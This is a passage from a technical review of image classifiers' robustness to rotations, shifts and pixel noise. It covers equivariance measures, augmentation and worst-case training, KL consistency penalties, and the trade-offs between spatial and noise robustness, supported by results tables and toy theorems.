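$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\ \tau_{-t}\big(f(\tau_t(x))\big)$$

This is the Lie derivative, and it is zero if f is shift-equivariant. The output of a whole classifier is a list of K probabilities, which have no position to shift back, so the Lie derivative is just their rate of change. Squaring and averaging gives the local equivariance error:

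$$\text{LEE} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Suppose a shift moves probability from "otter" to "beaver" at a rate of 0.1 per pixel and leaves the other 998 labels alone. The squared length of the vector of these rates is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 labels gives 0.00002. This number means little by itself but is useful for comparing networks.

The main advantage of the derivative is that it obeys a chain rule. For a network with layers 1 to N,

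$$\mathcal{L}(\text{network}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i\,\mathcal{L}f_i$$

where the matrix J describes how strongly the later layers amplify or dampen a small error from layer i. This is how Gruver and colleagues traced errors to strides, nonlinear functions and the cutting of patches. Whole-pixel tests would miss the error from the nonlinear functions. The layers' contributions can partly cancel, however, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the total error.

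They then measured 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate networks had much lower errors for shifts, and the same trend held for rotations. Among networks of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between CNNs, vision transformers and mixers, which process patches without convolution or attention.

Scale and training had a large effect on error. Blurring before subsampling lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but larger networks and larger training sets lowered it more. A better training procedure also lowered the error of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, with the architecture unchanged. The procedure relied on blending training pictures and pasting pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

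These comparisons don't prove that accuracy causes invariance or the reverse. Probabilities change very little when a network is extremely confident, so greater confidence may explain part of the lower error. But Gruver and colleagues also found a similar trend when they measured consistency under shifts of up to ten pixels, so the trend does not depend on the derivative alone.

The learned invariance was weaker on unfamiliar pictures, consistent with the typicality result. Errors were higher on test pictures than on training pictures, and highest on medical images of tissue and retinas. CNNs and vision transformers had similar gaps, so convolution did not clearly help here.

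### Neighbouring video frames

Nearby video frames differ by small changes that occur naturally. Gu and colleagues took frames from YouTube clips of 23 kinds of object and compared each with the five frames before and after it, at 15 frames per second. They trained 12 CNN designs to classify the objects, each once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights.

Across these 24 networks, conditional accuracy on neighbouring frames correlated at 0.97 with conditional accuracy under crop shifts, so crop shifts seem to be a good stand-in for natural motion when comparing networks. But accuracy on neighbouring frames also correlated at 0.96 with robustness to changes in colour saturation, and both kinds of robustness rose with task accuracy, so the result does not show that shifts in particular cause the failures in video.

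Pixel distance was a poor measure of similarity between frames. For frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest difference at any pixel averaged 213 on a scale of 0 to 255. Only 1.6% of frame pairs had a largest difference of 16 or less, a common limit for pixel-noise attacks.

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured how classifiers did on the worst nearby video frame instead of the average one. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and compared it with up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people reviewed the pairs and removed those with wrong labels or visible differences such as fast motion, leaving about 81%. The researchers then calculated adversarial accuracy using the remaining frames in place of shifts, so a classifier had to be right on the chosen frame and all its remaining neighbors to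 be counted as correct.

On the first of Shankar and colleagues' two datasets, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 67.5% to 52.5%. They report a median loss of 16 points on that dataset and 10 on the second, although in their full results for the second, most networks lost 13 points or more. The human review reduced the losses only modestly. For a ResNet-152, it lowered the loss from 16.2 to 14.4 points on the first dataset and from 10.0 to 8.9 on the second.

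Even after the review, neighbouring frames can differ slightly in pose, lighting and compression as well as position. The studies tested only networks from 2019 or earlier, nearly all of them CNNs, so current networks may do better.

The best networks tested by Gu and colleagues lost only about 3% over a similar time span, mainly because the measure averages over frames. On the second dataset from Shankar and colleagues, which uses some of the same videos but was scored on the worst frame, the best network's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 84.7%, a relative loss of about 9%. Using the worst frame instead of the average thus roughly tripled the loss for the best networks, about as large an effect as the black frame had on the PyTorch ResNet-50.

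## Training experiments: augmentation and worst-case training

The simplest remedy for these failures is augmentation, which means randomly altering the training pictures, here by rotating and shifting them, while keeping their labels. The network's design stays the same. Augmentation works very well against random rotations and shifts, but how much it helps against the worst-case ones depends on the dataset.

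### Random rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues applied a new random rotation and shift, within the same limits as the attack, to each training picture every time they fed it to the network. They also tried worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random versions of the picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random | Worst of 775 | Worst shift | Worst rotation |
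| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 | 89.8 | 71.0 |
| | Augmentation | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| | Worst-of-10 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 | 24.7 |
| | Augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 79.0 | 76.3 |
| | Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 |
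| | Augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| | Worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |

Augmentation alone raises accuracy over the full grid from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the augmented network also classifies images under a single random transformation as accurately as unaltered images. The paper's introduction calls the CIFAR-10 gain marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 56 points.

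ImageNet is the exception. Grid accuracy rose by less than two points, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten. The augmented network did slightly better on randomly transformed pictures than on unaltered ones. It was trained on few nearly upright pictures, because the angles were spread evenly up to 30° either way, which puts only about one picture in 30 within 1° of upright.

That can't be the whole explanation, because worst-of-10 training draws from the same range and didn't lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Augmentation also lowered accuracy under the worst shift from 60% to 46%, close to the 45% of the network trained without random crops. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain this drop, but perhaps the random transformations replaced the usual crops in that run. When they placed the ImageNet pictures on a black canvas, augmentation raised grid accuracy from 15% to 29%, so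 the claim that it does almost nothing on ImageNet depends on one rather odd comparison.

Training on rotations of up to 40° and translations of up to about 13% of the image width, a wider range than the attacker may use, slightly raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 59% to 62% with augmentation and from 69% to 71% with worst-of-10 training. On ImageNet, it lowered the worst-of-10 result from 53% to 50%.

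### Training on the worst of ten

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. To withstand an attacker, the network should minimise the loss on the worst version of each picture:

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{T\in S}\ L\big(f_W(T(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f_W is the network with weights W, and S is the set of allowed transformations. This is called a min-max problem because the attacker maximises the loss that training minimises. Finding the maximum with the full grid would take 775 forward passes per training step. Worst-of-10 training instead uses the maximum over ten random draws from S. Each step then takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes roughly six times as long.

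Ten draws often miss a narrow range of harmful angles, but training uses each image many times, with new draws each time. In an experiment by Barbany Mayor, training made about 21 passes through MNIST, so each image got about 210 draws. Worst-of-10 training raised the grid accuracy of his more fragile network from 0% to 87%.

He also tried to make the search more efficient with an evolution strategy, which saves the most harmful transformation found for each digit and starts from it on the next pass. With ten tries per step, this reached 86%, slightly below random draws. With fifty, it reached 90% but took about five times as long to train. He did not test fifty random draws, so the gain may come from the extra tries rather than from the saved transformations. With all six affine parameters free, one of three training runs with the evolution strategy failed badly, and he recommends plain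 worst-of-10 training in that setting.

### Voting over several versions

Engstrom and colleagues also changed how a network classifies pictures without changing its weights. They made several copies of each test picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the picture's width, and took the most common label. This requires one forward pass per copy.

Voting strengthens the network's existing tendency. Suppose there are only two possible labels and eleven votes that err independently. The majority is right 99% of the time if each vote is right 80% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each vote is right 40% of the time.

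| Network | Unaltered, one pass | Unaltered, voting | Grid, one pass | Grid, voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 98.7 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 90.0 | 92.7 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 (wider range) | 91.0 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, augmentation | 66.0 | 72.4 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
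| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

Voting lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 points, because it replaced upright pictures with tilted ones, which the network classifies less accurately. It also made the ordinary MNIST network easier to attack. If the attacker has already turned a digit by 30°, voting may turn it further, to 45°, far outside what the network has learned to classify. After worst-of-10 training with the wider range, voting improved CIFAR-10 accuracy both on unaltered pictures and under attack, and the combination gave Engstrom and colleagues their best grid accuracy on that dataset, 82%.

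### Penalising changes in the output

Worst-of-10 training asks for the right label on a harmful version of the picture. Yang and colleagues add a direct demand that the network's output stay the same. In one version of their method, the network learns labels only from the original pictures, and the transformed ones enter through a penalty:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_W(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\max_{T\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p'\,\|\,p\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)=\sum_c p'_c\log\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

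Here p lists the label probabilities for the picture x, and p′ lists those for the transformed picture T(x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero when they are identical. If the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the original but 60% and 40% after a rotation, the divergence is 0.31, although the predicted label hasn't changed. λ sets the weight of this divergence relative to the ordinary loss. Another variant uses the squared L2 distance between the two outputs before they are converted into probabilities.

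| Training | CIFAR-10 unaltered | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN unaltered | SVHN grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| KL penalty, one random version | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty, worst of 10 | 90.8 | 77.3 | 96.0 | 92.3 |
| KL penalty, gradient search | 89.8 | 78.9 | 96.5 | 92.6 |

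With a single random version per step, the penalty matches worst-of-10 training with a fraction of the computation. Searching among ten versions adds about four points on CIFAR-10, but searching among twenty adds only 0.2 more. Yang and colleagues chose λ by looking at grid accuracy on the test pictures, which somewhat inflates the penalised networks' results. But the advantage held over a wide range of λ, so the choice of λ probably doesn't explain it.

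The last row is surprising because gradient attacks on rotations and shifts are weak, and Engstrom and colleagues had expected them to be of little use in training too. Without a penalty, five gradient steps did slightly worse than ten random draws (69.7% against 71.2%), but with the penalty they did better. Weak attacks may still help in training because it needs only a moderately harmful version of an image each time, while an attack has to find one that the classifier gets wrong.

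Building symmetry into a network did not remove the need for this training. Yang and colleagues tested a network whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. Its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17% with ordinary training and 72% with random rotations added to training. The second figure was close to that of the penalised network that took the least computation to train, and the equivariant network was about four points more accurate on unaltered pictures.

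They also trained a second network to estimate the rotation and shift so that software could undo them before classification. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 43% to 45%, partly because the picture was resampled twice and lost content at the edges. Accuracy rose to 83% or 84% when they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's angle and shifts and then transformed the picture only once, which is impossible with a photograph that is already tilted when it arrives.

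### Whether ordinary accuracy has to fall

Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a network can withstand rotations and shifts without losing any ordinary accuracy. They divide all pictures into separate groups, each containing the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one scene. If the correct label is the same throughout a group, the best prediction for one member is the best for all. Giving the whole group that prediction therefore minimises both the ordinary and the worst-case loss. If the data also contain every version in each group, any network with the lowest possible ordinary loss must give the same prediction for all versions in a group.

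The proof assumes that the network can represent every invariant function and that the groups don't overlap. In practice, training searches rotations of up to 30° from each picture's existing orientation, so a house number already tilted by 20° can end up tilted by 50°, outside its intended group.

The results fit the theory best on SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at various angles. Every penalised network in the table was more accurate on unaltered SVHN pictures than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the penalised networks lost one to three points. But when Yang and colleagues dropped the penalty and trained on both the original and the worst of ten versions, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures rose to 93.4%, above the ordinary network's 92.1%, and grid accuracy was still 68%. On CIFAR-100, the same training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 70% to 73% and grid accuracy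 from 5% to 36%. So accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't have to fall, even with limited data, though it did fall for the most robust networks.

A harsher penalty can do much more harm. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90°. They left out the 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. For each network, they computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction, and checked whether the maps rotated with the digit.

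| Training | Accuracy | Similarity of saliency maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation invariance built in | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 |

The penalty was half the squared distance between the outputs, before their conversion into probabilities, for the original and turned digits. Moskalev and colleagues explain its cost with a network that merely multiplies the picture by a matrix W. Let e be the pixel difference between a picture and its turned copy. Training on the penalty alone for a time t gives

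$$W(t)\,e = W(0)\,e\;\exp\!\big(-t\,\|e\|_2^2\big)$$

The response to e shrinks toward zero, and so does the response to any other difference that partly points in the same direction, including differences between digits. In their experiments, larger networks also became less sensitive to all kinds of changes. They raised the penalty weight until the similarity reached 0.95, whereas Yang and colleagues chose their weight based on grid accuracy. This probably explains much of the gap between losses of six and two points.

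### How far learned invariance extends

The low similarity of 0.17 suggests that the augmented network learned separate features for each orientation instead of a general rule about rotation. If so, its invariance should weaken on images unlike its training images, and Moskalev and colleagues found that it did.

Azulay and Weiss had tested the same idea for shifts. They trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, one on images randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, and one on images randomly enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation made predictions more stable under one-pixel shifts, but mainly within the range of transformations used in training. Azulay and Weiss call this partial invariance because it covers only patterns similar to the training images, while full invariance would cover any pattern. The training loss rewards stability only on the training images,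 so training does not push the network towards full invariance.

Accuracy also depends on how the empty edges of a rotated or translated image are filled. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a network augmented with black filling had a grid accuracy of 60% under black filling but 41% under reflected filling. A network augmented with reflected filling had 54% under reflected filling and 41% under black. Alternating between the two during training gave 57% under black filling and 53% under reflected, so the practical solution is to train with every type of filling expected in use.

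Training on one transformation may also fail to help with another. Barbany Mayor added mirrored digits to a network's training data, then tested it on rotations and shifts. Its accuracy against ten random tries was 14%, down from 27% without the mirrored digits. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that training ResNet-18 networks for invariance to rotation and shear also increased their invariance to flips, but training on flips did not help with rotation or shear.

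Whether invariance carries over from one class of object to another is less clear. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) trained networks on nine of the ten MNIST digits at eight evenly spaced angles, and on the tenth digit at all of those angles except upright. The networks were then tested on the tenth digit in its upright pose. A fully connected network, a CNN and a vision transformer all did far worse on this pose than on ordinary test digits, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. The networks did succeed on the missing pose when trained with many more angles.

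Perin and Deny explain this by treating a very wide network as a kernel machine, which in effect labels a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures. With eight angles, the nearest training poses of the missing digit are 45° away, and an upright 5 may look more like some other digit than like a 5 turned by 45°. With finely spaced angles, the training set always contains a nearly upright 5. The network then succeeds by matching the new picture to that one, and learns nothing from the other nine digits about how to recognize the tenth when it is turned.

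*Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) supports the opposite conclusion. CNNs trained on rotated, shifted and rescaled images of synthetic objects were about 90% accurate on transformed objects from new classes, in a test with five choices. As few as 50 training objects from ten classes were enough. Picking the right object out of five is easier than naming it among all the classes a network knows, and the choices in this test included no familiar classes. Both results may therefore hold if the network's features tolerate rotation fairly well but its final layer doesn't apply this tolerance to a pose it has never seen for that class.

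Perin and Deny also cite theoretical work from 2024 on ensembles, which average the outputs of many separately trained networks. With perfectly augmented training data, the ensemble becomes equivariant even on pictures unlike the training set, but the individual networks may not be.

### Newer training methods

Augmentation remains hard to outperform. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) compares several networks designed to straighten a picture before classifying it. It trains all of them on augmented pictures because the datasets contain too little natural variation in angle and size.

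For networks that require too much compute to retrain, *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) attaches a small trainable adapter network to the output of a fixed network. Training makes the adapter's output stable under a chosen alteration while preserving the structure of the original features. In one test with noisy images, this raised accuracy from 58% to 86%. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses a KL consistency penalty much like that of Yang and colleagues, but applies it to mild noise and blur instead of rotations and shifts.

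Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, penalise changes in the parts of the picture that a prediction depends on. Their method, published in July 2026, fine-tunes a trained network in the following steps:

1. Divide the picture into 16 regions and add them one at a time to a blank image, each time choosing the region that best supports the predicted label.
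2. Stop when the network gives that label a score of 0.7 from the chosen regions alone.
3. Transform the picture, for example by flipping it, and work out where the chosen regions have moved.
4. Penalise the network if any other region scores higher than the corresponding one at each step, or if the full set no longer reaches the required score.

The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area, and only in every twentieth training step. Even so, one pass through ImageNet with a vision transformer took 5.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

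| Test pictures | ResNet-50, baseline | ResNet-50, with penalty | ConvNeXt-B, baseline | ConvNeXt-B, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 80.34 | 80.22 | 83.75 | 83.45 |
| Shifted crops | 72.58 | 72.61 | 78.07 | 77.94 |
| Rotation | 67.65 | 68.34 | 75.38 | 75.22 |
| Affine warp | 77.82 | 78.45 | 80.04 | 80.83 |
| Scale | 75.82 | 76.67 | 78.89 | 79.71 |

Averaged over the four kinds of transformation, accuracy rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B. Most of the gain came from warping and rescaling. For shifts, the change was 0.03 points in one network and −0.13 in the other, and ConvNeXt-B also got slightly worse at rotations. Jiao and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

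The test measured average accuracy over rotations of 15°, 30° and 45° in either direction and ten crop positions, so its result can't be compared with the 21 points that worst-of-10 training added to ImageNet grid accuracy. Jiao and colleagues also write that their vision transformer improved under every geometric transformation, but the table they cite covers other benchmarks, such as sketches and corrupted photographs.

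## Adversarial training against pixel noise and its effect on rotations and shifts

In worst-of-10 training, a network trains on pictures rotated and shifted in the ways that harm it most. Noise training does the same with pixel noise, which may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual method for finding harmful noise is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like the gradient attack on angles and shifts but changes the pixels instead.

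Shifting an image by even one pixel can change pixel values by far more than the noise budget allows, so training against pixel noise does not guarantee robustness to shifts. It could still have helped if it made networks less fragile in general.

### Noise-trained networks on the grid

Engstrom and colleagues ran their 775-point grid on noise-trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

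| Network | Unaltered | One random | Worst of 775 | Worst shift | Worst rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 | 89.8 | 71.0 |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 | 34.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 | 59.0 | 21.0 |

On MNIST, adversarial training against pixel noise made shifts much more harmful, while rotations on their own remained about as harmful as before. On CIFAR-10, the training made little difference to either. The noise-trained network is less accurate on unmodified pictures, but of those it gets right, it still classifies 74% correctly after the worst shift and 26% after the worst rotation, compared with 71% and 27% for the ordinary network.

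Later experiments found effects in opposite directions. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reported that noise training raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 5.9% to about 9%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) used a 300-point grid and reported that accuracy fell from 26% to 19%. On MNIST, the ordinary networks in both studies had grid accuracy near zero, so noise training could hardly lower it. Noise training clearly fails to protect against rotations and shifts, but the large drop on MNIST may be specific to one network.

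On MNIST, a network can also learn to resist pixel noise without learning anything about shapes. Tramèr and Boneh found filters in the first layer of a noise-trained MNIST network that ignore pixel values below 0.3, the size of the noise budget. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so this threshold removes most of the noise, but it doesn't help the network classify a shifted digit.

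### Noise on top of a rotation

An attacker can also rotate and shift a picture and then add noise. When Engstrom and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops that each attack caused alone. They concluded that the two weaknesses are largely independent.

In networks trained to resist both attacks, combining them can do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Rowe and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against different attacks using TRADES, which adds a KL penalty like Yang and colleagues' for predictions that change under attack. In the table, "either" means the attacker picks noise or a rotation and shift for each picture, and "both" means the attacker adds noise on top of the worst rotation and shift.

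| Attack used in training | Unaltered | Noise | Rotation and shift | Either | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whichever is worse for the picture | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Random choice of noise, rotation and shift, or both | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

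The network trained on whichever attack is worse loses 34 percentage points of accuracy to noise and 7 to rotations and shifts. If the combined attack caused the sum of these losses, the network would keep 43% accuracy, but it keeps 14%. The last network comes closer to its expected accuracy, keeping 35% rather than 42%, probably because it was trained on combined attacks as well as separate ones.

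Combining rotations and shifts with pixel noise makes an attack stronger even when the total amount of perturbation is limited. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use, for example, half the allowed angle and shift and half the allowed noise. On MNIST, networks trained on both attacks were 84% accurate against an attacker who had to choose one or the other, and 63% accurate against one who could mix them. On CIFAR-10, mixing lowered accuracy from 66% to 56%.

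### A theorem on toy data

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data no classifier can resist both attacks. Each example in their toy data has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features, which play the part of pixels:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N(y,\ 1/\alpha^2),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\ 1),\qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$$

Here 𝒩(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. With α = 2 and d = 200, the strong feature x₀ averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the right label 98% of the time. A weak feature averages ±0.14 with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right only 56% of the time. However, the sign of the sum of all 200 weak features is also right 98% of the time.

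Noise with a budget of 2η, about 0.28, can move the average of each weak feature from +0.14 to −0.14, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature, x₀, hardly changes, and a classifier that uses only x₀ is still wrong less than 8% of the time, so relying on the strong feature helps against noise.

Adversarial training against pixel noise makes a classifier more vulnerable to shifts. The features sit on a grid, and a rotation or shift swaps the strong feature, x₀, with the weak feature at one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier that reads x₀ from its usual place then reads a weak feature instead. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and adds up the remaining features avoids this problem and has an error of at most 5% under shifts, but noise defeats it.

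The proof shows that no cleverer classifier escapes:

1. Take examples with the label +1 and swap the strong feature into a random one of the N positions. A single value near +1 is hard to spot among values that vary by about 1 anyway, so the result looks almost like data with only weak features. The statistical difference is of order 1/√N.
2. Do the same to made-up examples in which the strong feature points to −1 and the weak features to +1. The result again looks almost like data with only weak features, so it also looks almost like the result of step 1.
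3. The attacker can therefore take an example from step 1 and undo the swap as if the hidden feature had pointed to −1. In effect, the attacker finds a value among the N positions that could pass for a strong feature of −1 and puts it in the place of x₀. The example now has an apparent strong feature of −1 and weak features that point to +1.
4. Take an example with the label −1 and add noise that reverses its weak features. It too has a strong feature of −1 and weak features that point to +1.

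The examples from steps 3 and 4 look almost the same but have opposite labels, so a classifier loses on one whatever accuracy it gains on the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least ½ minus a term of order 1/√N. For N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh calculated a minimum average error of about 42.5%, although a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error on that attack below 10%.

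The result depends on the strong feature being easy to hide. If it averaged ±10 instead of ±1, a classifier could find the most extreme value in the 49 positions and resist both attacks. The strong feature is also a single pixel, so a swap separates it from its surroundings. An ear in a photograph is a pattern of many pixels that move together, and a network can detect that pattern anywhere. The result also requires the weak features to be interchangeable and the noise budget to be large enough to reverse them all. Tramèr and Boneh note that such data are much simpler than real data.

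Rowe and colleagues proved that, on similar data, no linear classifier does better than guessing against the combined attack. Their proof doesn't cover deeper networks.

### Strengthening one kind of training at a time

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, tested the conflict with random rotations and shifts instead of worst-case ones. They trained networks on rotations up to a maximum angle, which they varied from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°, and measured how often noise changed the label. They also trained networks with noise budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and measured how often a random rotation or shift changed the label. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, increasing either kind of training made networks less stable under the other attack. They found the same on Tiny ImageNet (64×64-pixel images in 200 classes) and in networks with built-in equivariance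 to quarter turns.

Their accuracy figures for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 give a more mixed picture. The noise budget here is 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Random rotation up to 180° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Noise | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
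| Noise on rotated pictures | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |

Noise training lowered accuracy under rotation by less than one point. Rotation training couldn't lower accuracy under noise of this size, because the ordinary network's accuracy was already zero. The two goals conflict when one network has to learn both. Training in two stages fails because the network loses what it learned in the first stage. Training on both attacks at once gives lower accuracy under each attack than training on that attack alone, and accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to 55%. *Can we have it all?* reports in its supplement that running the noise attack for 100 steps instead of ten lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy only from 45.1% to 43.3%, so a weak attack doesn't explain these results.

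Kamath and colleagues also prove a theorem, but its bound is useful only when the strong feature is unreliable. In their toy data, that feature stays in place under every transformation and gives the right label with probability p. If a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least 1 − η (here η is an error rate), its accuracy under random transformations is at most ηp/(1 − p). With p = 0.6, a classifier that is 80% accurate under noise can be at most 30% accurate under transformations. With p = 0.95 and the same accuracy under noise, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on accuracy under transformations. A classifier that used only the strong feature would then be 95% accurate under both attacks.

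### Whether shift invariance itself weakens a network

Building invariance into a network's design may also make it less robust to pixel noise. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two pictures, a white dot and a black dot on grey. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the pictures are an L2 distance of 2 apart, so a classifier with its boundary halfway between them tolerates noise of length 1.

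A linear classifier that must give the same label to every cyclic shift of a dot can't use the dot's position. All it can use is the sum of the pixels, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. Subtracting 1/d from each of the d pixels brings the white dot's sum to zero, and this noise has length

$$\sqrt{d\cdot(1/d)^2}=1/\sqrt d$$

For a 28-by-28 picture, that is about 0.036, which is too small to see. Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer CNN with global average pooling behaves the same way on this pair, and trained CNNs came close to the prediction.

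One test on real data compared MNIST networks that differed only in how far the image wrapped around at its borders. The network without wrapping, an ordinary fully connected one, gave an image the same label after a random shift 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with the most wrapping. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to noise.

On ImageNet, the older CNN AlexNet had a consistency of 78%, compared with more than 85% for the other CNNs, but its accuracy fell less under noise. Two vision transformers were also less consistent but more robust to noise than two ResNets. These networks differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are weak evidence about shift invariance.

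Shift invariance can make a network less or more robust to noise, depending on the data. Singla and colleagues trained networks on artificial signals and measured the average length of the noise needed to fool them. When each class contained 50 random signals, this length was 0.113 for the fully connected network and only 0.033 for the shift-invariant one. When the classes contained waves of different frequencies, it was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the shift-invariant one. Shifting a random signal produces many new directions that the classifier has to handle, whereas shifting a wave only produces mixtures of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency.

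*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) found that ten-layer equivariant CNNs, which have symmetry built in, were more robust to adversarial noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than an ordinary CNN, even without training on noise. The networks are small, and a version with both rotation and scale equivariance did worse than the ordinary CNN on images with changes such as altered brightness.

### Training against both

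A gradual training schedule recovers much of the accuracy that naive combinations lose. Kamath and colleagues raised the rotation range (120°, 150°, 180°) and the noise budget (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) each time the learning rate dropped. Starting from a rotation-trained network, this gave 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 37% under noise and 63% under rotation. These accuracies are 4 to 12 points higher than those from training on both at full strength from the start.

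In Rowe and colleagues' experiments, which covered a smaller range of transformations, the random mixture of attacks came even closer to the specialists. It scored less than 4 points below them under noise and 6 under rotations and shifts.

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, also tested local warps, which move each pixel by its own small amount. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised the average accuracy under warps from 9% to 72% but lowered it under rotations, shifts and other affine changes from 57% to 19%. They link this to noise-trained networks responding mostly to outlines, while rotation-trained networks respond to pixels all over the picture.

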